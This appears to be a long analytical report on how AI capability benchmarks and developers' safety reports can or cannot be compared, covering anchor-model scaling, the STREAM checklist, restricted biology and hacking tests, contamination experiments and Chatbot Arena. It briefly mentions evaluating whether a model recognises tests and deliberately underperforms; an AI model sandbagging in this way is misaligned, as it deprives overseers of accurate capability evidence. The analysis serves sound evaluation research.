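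Across ordinary tests, the assumption of a single ability is a fair approximation. Epoch AI compared 17 standard tests (benchmarks) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension accounts for only about half the variation in scores. A second, weaker dimension mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models do better at long computer tasks and worse at vision and mathematics than their overall level suggests. If a Claude model were the only anchor, a mathematics test would look too hard compared with a programming test.

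The assumption probably holds less well for dangerous capabilities, because developers try to remove them without weakening the model's other abilities. Unlearning, for example, is meant to remove hazardous knowledge and leave the rest intact, so Li and colleagues' altered Zephyr-7B would be a poor anchor for linking scores on a biology test to scores on a general one.

The anchor also needs the same elicitation as the models it links. Suppose X and Y are equally hard, but Y's evaluator gives R two attempts at each item and counts either success. A model with a 50% chance on each independent attempt would then score 75%, which would make Y look about one logit easier than X. This introduces little error if B also gets two attempts, because the extra attempt becomes part of how easy Y is. But if a developer spends weeks eliciting its own model's best performance and runs the anchor only once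 with default settings, its own model will look more able than it is.

A contaminated anchor also distorts comparisons between models that never saw the leaked items. If R had trained on some of X's questions and scored 73% on X instead of 50%, X and Y would look equally hard. A's lead over B would disappear, even though neither model's score had changed.

When two versions of a test share items, an analyst can check whether those items behave the same way in both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for translated tests. It aligns each language's scale with English using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, then tests whether each remaining item has become harder or easier in translation. An evaluator could use a similar check to find items that are unusually easy for one company's models, but would need results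 for each item.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to reading much into the units. It argues that going from a 50% chance of beating someone on a maths test to 73% and then 88% doesn't mean gaining equal amounts of mathematical ability. That seems right, because the steps are equal on the logit scale, which the formula defines in terms of log-odds, not ability. A well-made link between tests can support the claim that one model is ahead of another, but it can't show that the lead means twice as much as some other lead, or how much more harm the better model could do.

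### Epoch AI's common scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to combine 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model and benchmark pairs, so the scale depends on models that took several of the same tests. The team left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Their formula works with a model's average score on a whole benchmark and adds a slope, α, to the Rasch model:

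expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is shallow when a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, because a model then learns to solve the harder tasks gradually as it improves. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

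Epoch AI maintains a newer version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why slopes matter using two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty of about 145. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, but a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The Rasch model, which has no slopes, would predict equal scores on the two benchmarks at every level.

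The common scale worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in results on average. It also tracked METR's measure of how long a task a model can finish, which was not used to calculate the scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Many scores came from outside sources that had used different prompts and software. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Because the method uses average scores rather than results on each question, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

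Developers may also publish only their best scores. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI counters this by running many tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't do either for a test that only the developer has.

Anthropic has already had trouble linking scores from restricted tests to public ones. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it used its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two indexes use much the same mathematics, but Anthropic warned that its results were "not directly comparable" to Epoch AI's public scores because only a few models and tests connected the internal data to the public data. Outsiders can't strengthen the link because they don't have the internal tests.

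In June 2026, Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking tests, many of them restricted, including ones from UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used only scores and did not run the restricted tests itself. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. The interval is wide, but it supports the claim that the model was ahead.

Much of Epoch AI's work was finding out what each score meant. Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and the much stronger one it gave to partners in April. Some commentators had argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to results from the early version. It entered the two versions separately. It also made separate entries for the old and new versions of OpenAI's hacking challenges, which OpenAI had rebuilt between models. For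 a restricted test that several developers use, it asked the owner, Irregular, to confirm that their scores were comparable. It had to leave out one UK AISI result because the institute had published how often the model completed the exercise but not its average progress. The institute could have published that average without releasing any test questions.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each specialised index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A specialised index can therefore show that a model is unusually good at hacking, but not whether hacking ability as a whole is growing faster than other abilities, which limits its use in safety claims.

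### Comparing conclusions instead of scores

Two threshold claims can both be sound even if nothing links the tests behind them. Suppose one developer gives model A test X, where a score of 80% would indicate a dangerous level of capability, and A scores 60%. Another developer gives model B test Y, where the cut-off is 50%, and B scores 30%. Without an anchor between the tests, we can't tell which model is more capable. But each claim only compares a model with the cut-off on the test it took. Shifting Y's scale up by five logits would raise B's ability estimate and the cut-off by the same amount, so B would still be below the cut-off.

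A reader can therefore conclude that both models fall short of the level, provided that both cut-offs mark the same level. Showing that they do takes evidence from outside the two scores, which human experts could supply. If similar experts took both tests and each cut-off is set at their average score, the experts serve as the anchor. The anchor would be weak if the experts for one test answered only questions from their own field while the experts for the other also answered questions outside theirs.

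Threshold claims can also be valid when some data are missing. The model that scored 70% on 477 of 500 items would score at most 71.4% on all 500, so it is below a cut-off of 75%. With a cut-off of 70%, the missing items could determine whether its full score is below the cut-off.

Small samples are harder to correct for. If an evaluator rules out a capability only when the whole 95% interval for a model's score is below 50%, the model can get at most 10 items right on a 33-item test (30%) and 217 on a 477-item test (45%). An evaluator with a small restricted test may therefore be unable to rule out a capability that an evaluator with a larger test could, even if both test the same model.

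If the developers' policies define different levels, even the conclusions stop being comparable. Suppose A's policy sets its level at 1 logit on a common scale and B's policy sets it at 2. If A has an ability of 0.5 and B has an ability of 1.5, both developers can truthfully report that their model is below the threshold, though B would have needed stronger safeguards under A's policy. A reader could rank the models if B had reached the higher level and A had missed the lower one. In practice, it may not be clear which level is higher. One policy might define its level as giving significant help to a novice and another as speeding up a team of experts, and a model could do either without the other.

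Some threshold claims don't rest on test scores. Anthropic has a set of automated tests, and a low enough score on them would rule out that a model could do the work of the company's AI researchers. Mythos Preview scored above nearly all the cut-offs. On one task it made the training of a language model 52 times faster, where the cut-off was four times. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because the model had not come close to replacing senior researchers in the company's daily work. That conclusion may well have been correct, but another evaluator couldn't check it by running the same tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for its judgement was hard to make clear to others.

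## What developers' reports say they tested

Outsiders who want to compare safety claims usually have to rely on model reports to learn how many items a test has, how many the developer ran and how it elicited the answers. In 2025 a group of researchers made a checklist of details like these, and three of them then applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The STREAM checklist

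*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Two of the authors work at SecureBio, which makes some of the tests that the standard covers. The first version applies only to benchmarks, not to trials with human participants or to red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

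The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and an example item with a response |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of items, the scoring method, how the authors made and checked the marking criteria, and details of the human or AI graders |
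| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods |
| Performance | 3 | Summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and who they were, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

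A report partly meets a criterion if it contains a minimum set of details, and fully meets it if it also contains most of a longer list. No single test needs to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when an AI model does. Another three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't, so normally at most 23 apply to any one test.

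Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit them from the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. This statement can assure readers that somebody competent has examined the material, but it won't help them compare two developers' tests unless the same body has seen both and describes how they differ.

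STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a useless test described in detail could score higher than an excellent one summarised in two lines. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to replicate a result even from a very detailed report, because the model version, the test or the software around the model may be private.

### Three reports from spring 2025

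*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have written them to satisfy it.

For most tests, two analysts independently went through every applicable criterion, recorded the passages that supported their judgement and wrote a short rationale. The Gemini report had only one initial analyst because time was short. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. Finally, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

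The procedure is careful, but all three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of a good report. They acknowledge that reasonable people using the same rubric could disagree with some of their judgements.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best mark that any test in any of the three reports received. They call this the best current practice. It at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. A developer that copied the best available example each time would therefore have done fairly well, but individual tests usually did much worse:

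- For ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. For a set of long-form questions on biological risk, it met 8 of 22.
- The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them, which call for example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

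Secrecy could explain the first two, since an example question might reveal something hazardous or leak into training data, and elicitation methods might help attackers or be commercially valuable. It is a weaker explanation for the third, because a developer can state, without releasing any questions, which pattern of scores would have led it to assign a higher risk level. Anthropic already published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results. OpenAI used its own thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They ask only that it publish an indicative set of results in advance, which it could later revise.

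Many smaller gaps were unrelated to access. The Gemini report met only five criteria for some tests, including WMDP, which is public. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could fix some omissions by copying basic facts, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, from the paper that introduced the test.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison wasn't always fair, however, because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one.

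All three reports included some form of SecureBio's virology test and some part of LAB-Bench, but they used different versions and reported different details. The Gemini and o3 reports used an early variant of the virology test with a slightly different set of questions. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a baseline but no intervals. OpenAI also used an easier answer format than SecureBio later recommended, which hid a difference between o3 and its predecessor. For LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers, and Reed and colleagues praise how clearly it explained the change.

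These comparisons can show whether a developer gave readers enough information to interpret a result, but not whether the developer skipped a step or just didn't report it. If a report gives no elicitation details, the developer may have spent weeks on careful elicitation or used a single default prompt. Readers also can't tell from the documents alone whether a developer left out an unfavourable test.

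The three reports also don't represent the industry well, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for these risks and had published enough to assess. A July 2025 table covering seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1.

### The 33 bioweapons questions

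One test in the Opus 4 report is a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" from the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic says the questions cover biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". The report does not include an example question.

Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this description what a model has to do. It might retrieve facts or plan a course of action. It might answer precise questions or interpret vague instructions, and a good answer might be a broad outline or a detailed technical procedure.

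Suppose 22 of the 33 questions ask for textbook facts and the other 11 concern steps where amateurs usually fail. A model that knows all the facts and none of the hard steps gets 22 right, or 67%. So does a model that knows half the facts and all the hard steps, which is much more worrying. A reader who knew only the score and the number of questions could calculate the margin of error but couldn't tell which of these models had been tested.

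The description doesn't help much with comparison either. If another developer published a score on its own weapons questions, a reader couldn't judge whether the two sets covered the same steps or were similarly hard. Running an anchor model on both sets could show which was harder, but not whether they measured the same thing.

Here the obstacle is restricted access, though a small disclosure would help. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with its most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen. OpenAI did something similar in a 2024 study of biological threats. Publishing one redacted question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. Readers would get some idea of the format and level of detail, though they would have to trust Anthropic that the example was typical. An outside body that had seen all 33 questions could confirm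 this.

Anthropic also used other tests to assess Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute counts at least ten chemical and biological evaluations in the report, including a trial of whether people could plan to acquire a weapon with the model's help.

### A public test with the same problem

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in software projects. It measures general programming ability rather than danger, and OpenAI retired it in 2026. All 500 tasks are public, so it shows how far published scores can diverge when everyone has access to the tasks.

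The record comes from *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026). Arnav also wrote OpenAI's post on why the company no longer considered the benchmark a meaningful signal of programming ability.

| Model | Tasks | Tools and reasoning | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool | — |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off | — |
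| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently 500 | Apparently the same as Claude 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently 500 | Reasoning on | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Apparently 500 | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | — | 4, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file operations and a tool for submitting answers | 10 |

Arnav concludes that almost none of the scores in one of Anthropic's comparison tables are comparable. That conclusion is a bit too strong if the scores differ only in how many runs were averaged. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. With 500 tasks, the standard error from random variation between runs is at most about one percentage point for five runs and half a point for 25.

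As in the earlier example of a 477-item run, the missing tasks could reverse a close ranking, but they couldn't make a weak model look like a strong one.

Changing the tools or the reasoning setting is more serious, because it could affect any of the 500 tasks. Two published averages don't show how much of the gap comes from a better model and how much from letting it reason before answering. To find out, someone would have to rerun the older model with the new settings.

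Other tests have similar histories. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI scored o1 by a majority vote of 64 answers and o3 by a majority vote of eight. Later it seems to have dropped voting and let models use tools. Voting changes what the score measures, unlike averaging more runs. A model that often finds the right answer but sometimes slips can score much higher by majority vote than it does on average in single attempts.

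Arnav, who would like outside auditors to run the tests, attributes some of the changes to the rush before a launch. A team may plan ten runs, lose three to technical faults and report only five, because everyone else is ready to release the model. Sharing more test items would not solve any of these problems. Developers would need to agree on a procedure, or at least rerun their older models when they changed it.

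### The reports of autumn 2026

Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) seems to continue this trend, with separate sections on threat modelling, elicitation, external testing, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A fair measure of the change would require applying STREAM to the new reports, as Reed and colleagues recommended, because a report can have more sections and still lack the details a reader needs.

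Some tests now appear in the results of more than one developer, while others belong to one.

| Test | Reported by | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | Anthropic; apparently OpenAI, under another name | Licensed items, with several releases and answer formats |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safeguards and procedure may differ |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Anthropic and OpenAI | More than one set of results under the same name |
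| SEC-bench Pro (hacking) | OpenAI and Google | Procedure may differ |
| Bio-Probe (biology) | OpenAI | Internal test built on unpublished experiments |
| EUREKA-Bench (biology) | OpenAI | Internal test |

SecureBio's virology test is the clearest link between Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology testing. Anthropic used it in June 2026 to assess whether Claude Mythos 5 could help make known biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, includes a test called Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting. Its name and answer format suggest that it is probably a form of SecureBio's test. It would help if both developers stated which release and questions they used.

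OpenAI's private biology tests are quite different from the 33 weapons questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Secrecy is useful here mainly because the model can't have seen the answers in training, and it stops being useful once the academics publish. The test also relies on a small sample from few sources, with some results presumably from the same laboratory.

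EUREKA-Bench tests how well a model can invent methods for predicting biological properties, such as protein stability. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. Another developer would need both the data and OpenAI's way of judging novelty to get a comparable score.

A private test may play only a small part in a safety claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests used to judge whether a model reaches the company's High or Critical levels in their own sections, apart from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers compare threshold claims, because they can concentrate on the tests that bear directly on them.

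Hacking tests overlap more. Anthropic lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses ExploitGym problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces a table in which OpenAI compares its models with Anthropic's on ExploitGym. In that table, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%.

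Differences in ability may not fully explain the 12-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. OpenAI measured its highest hacking scores without the safeguards that protect the public version. If Fable ran with its safeguards on, some of its failures may have been refusals. In that case, a fairer comparison would use Mythos 5.1, which outsiders can test only with Anthropic's permission. Access to the models therefore remains unequal even though both companies have the test.

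A test's name isn't enough to identify what was tested. In the same table, Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a separate entry labelled June–August 2026. Quoting only the first figure would suggest that the test could no longer measure improvement.

OpenAI and Google both report results on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI gives 85.4% for Astra, and The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports 88.2% for Google's model with its guardrails off. Both companies tested without their usual safeguards, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the 2.8-point gap. If both models took the same items and their results had a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a lead this small from chance would take about 560 items. Different tools or numbers of attempts could also produce a gap of this size.

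The conclusions are harder to compare than the scores. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 could help make known biological or chemical weapons (its CB-1 level) but did not reach CB-2, which concerns novel ones, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across a portfolio of tests and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A reader can partly tell from this what would have changed the conclusion, but to check it they need to see the evidence on Mythos 5.1 and know which weaknesses were decisive.

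Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in its contents, so even Anthropic's own claims about such weapons may use different definitions.

Some recent reports contain statements from outside testers, though these aren't always the kind that STREAM recommends. For Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) summarized its evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. METR had access to the model through an interface and received some information from Anthropic. The summary gives METR's opinion of the model but doesn't confirm that Anthropic's private biology tests were sound. The kind of statement STREAM recommends would have to come from someone who had examined those tests.

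METR also tells readers that another of its publications calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Without that note, someone comparing the two documents could easily think they describe different models.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because one name can cover versions that behave differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. An early version with the external biological filters off rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A report that gave only the model's name and refusal rate could therefore have shown almost any rate from near zero to 100%.

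## Experiments that vary the test or the model version

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI reported a score closer to 10%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, the December figure came from a pre-release version of the model, and FrontierMath had changed between the two reports. The two scores are therefore not enough to determine how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the questions.

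A study that changes only one thing can separate such causes. A few researchers have run experiments like this, and some published results happen to differ in only one important respect.

### One correct answer or all of them

According to Reed and colleagues, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test in the easier format that OpenAI used, where a model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested the two models in the harder format, where a model must select every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

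A model that recognises one correct statement but can't judge the rest gets full credit in the easier format and none in the harder one. If o3 had mainly improved at judging the rest, only the harder format would show it. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores. Saturation at 59% would be odd unless many of the remaining questions have faulty answers or can't be answered from the information given. Chance could also have hidden an improvement, because with about 300 questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models is up to eight points.

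The same margin means o3's nine-point lead in the harder format is probably real if SecureBio used the whole test. If it used a text-only subset of about 100 questions, like the one Reflection ran on Beam, the lead could easily be due to chance.

This comparison is mostly about method, since OpenAI had permission to use the questions and still published a result that hid a likely improvement. It isn't a controlled experiment, because different organisations ran the two tests and OpenAI used an early version with slightly different questions. Prompts and model versions may also have differed.

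### Leaked questions

Early studies looked for signs of contamination in finished models. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They compared how well each model continued the exact text of a problem and its solution with how well it continued paraphrases written by ChatGPT. A model that has memorised the originals should do much better on them.

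In one check, a model had to produce the next five tokens exactly at five random points in the text. The small model Qwen-1.8B succeeded at all five points on 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems. Xu and colleagues concluded that about half of the 31 models may have used the training problems. Using them is legitimate, since they exist for training, but scores are hard to compare if developers don't disclose it.

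The exact-match check could also miss a leak. Aquila2-34B was known to have been trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but it had apparently learned a reformatted version, so it kept writing "The answer is" where the original had a row of symbols. Even when the check found a leak, it didn't show how many points the leak had added to a score.

To measure that, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately leaked a test into the training data. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The training text included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and kept the amount of training text per parameter the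 same.

With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

The size of the advantage also depended on temperature, a setting chosen by evaluators that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Each random choice can make a model depart from a memorised solution, so scores fell more on questions with long solutions than on those with short ones. Two evaluators could therefore test the same contaminated model on the same questions and get very different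 scores because they used different temperatures.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution. For each level of contamination, they fitted a curve:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the computing effort spent on training, and C₀ and α are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls. E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. For uncontaminated text, the estimated floor was 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models got below it, even with one copy of the test, so a single leak lowered the loss more than unlimited computing effort would. That single copy had no visible effect on the score, so measuring loss can reveal leaks too small to matter for a comparison of scores. Outsiders usually can't measure loss on closed models, because developers rarely give them the necessary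 probabilities.

Later training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak. Training on MATH's official practice problems lowered the loss for models that had seen few copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen many, apparently because the latter forgot some of what they had memorised. A worse result after further training can therefore be a sign that the effect of a leak is fading.

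The team used the same test and settings for every model in the main comparison, so the experiment separates the effect of exposure to the test items from the effect of method. Its numbers don't transfer directly to today's models. For the largest model, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so it would take about 340,000 copies of MATH to make up the same share. However, larger models in the experiment gained more from any given number of copies, and a leak into a later, smaller stage of training would be less diluted.

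The team also found a large error that had nothing to do with access, since both the questions and the software were public. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, the widely used scoring software the team started with, marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. After the team worked with the developers to fix it, the software marked 100% as correct.

### Public and reserve questions in 2026

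Tests with both public and private questions allow a similar check on current models, with no training needed. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, and the gap ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points across models. It averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

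The public tasks may be easier, so a gap alone doesn't show contamination. But every model was tested on the same two sets, so a general difference in difficulty can't easily explain why OpenAI's gap was more than twice that of the open-source models. That difference could still reflect what each company's models are good at. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to look further and not as evidence of contamination, which seems right given how few models it compares.

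*GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, found almost no difference between its public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimated from the public set had a correlation of about 0.97 with ability estimated from the private set. This is good evidence that the two sets measure the same thing, but weaker evidence that the public set will stay uncontaminated, because later models will have had more opportunity to train on it.

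FrontierMath comes closer to a test of unequal access, because one developer has many of the problems and its rivals don't. OpenAI funded the benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and didn't at first explain who had access to the data. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20. If having the problems helped OpenAI's models, the models should do better on those 28 than on the other 20.

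| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, in either of two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three related models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, did better on the held-out problems than on the others. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The held-out problems may just be easier. Epoch AI reports that the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro isn't statistically significant, and the three results aren't independent because the models are related and were tested on the same 48 problems.

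On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro's result went the other way. It solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI has the solutions and 42% of the rest. That gap isn't significant either, because the second group has only 53 problems, so the gap's margin of error is about 15 points. OpenAI also has the questions for those 53, so the comparison tests only whether having the solutions helps.

These results give no clear sign that access raised OpenAI's scores, but they couldn't detect a modest effect. A fairer test would also run both sets on a model from a company without access. If that model had the same gap, the cause would be a difference in difficulty between the sets. The held-out problems are also not fully secret, because Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on them by hand through the ChatGPT website, which sent them to OpenAI's servers.

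A reserve set can't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types and concludes that a private set deals with only one. Some contamination arises during a run, so a test's owner can't rule it out when releasing the test. In a mild example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

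The five types may be hard to apply. When two outside coders used them to classify published documents, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single coder who repeated the exercise reached 0.84. Only 13% of the documents reported how much elicitation effort the evaluator had allowed.

Errors in FrontierMath were a larger problem, and in June 2026 they led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the questions (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). All the comparisons above used the old version. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from roughly 35% to about 72.5% after the update, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

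If the first figure is right, GPT-5.5 solved about 17 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. These changes could have raised the score to at most about 71%, and only if every correction turned a failure into a success and all the removed problems were failures. So nearly every correction must have helped, or something else also changed between the runs. Either way, faulty answers probably affected the score much more than OpenAI's access to the problems did. Keeping the problems secret may have made the errors harder to find.

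### Unequal data on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses its users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers to estimate each model's strength, π, so that the probability of model i beating model j is:

P = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is the Rasch formula with an opposing model in place of a question. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and 243 models. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers who run their own models receive every prompt sent to those models, so they can learn what users ask.

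To find out how useful Arena data is, the team trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Each had the same amount of further training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. The team then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
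|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled without improvement on the general test. This is the clearest evidence here that unequal access to data can change a ranking, because the starting model, the amount of training and the test all stayed the same. However, this evidence concerns the data a developer can train on, not the data an evaluator can see.

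LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard isn't the Arena, since it uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rankings have a 98.6% correlation. But that correlation comes from models in general and might not hold for one trained heavily on Arena data, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be smaller than on ArenaHard.

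The second complaint is about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. Even if all the variants were equally good, the one that happened to get the most favorable votes would have an inflated score.

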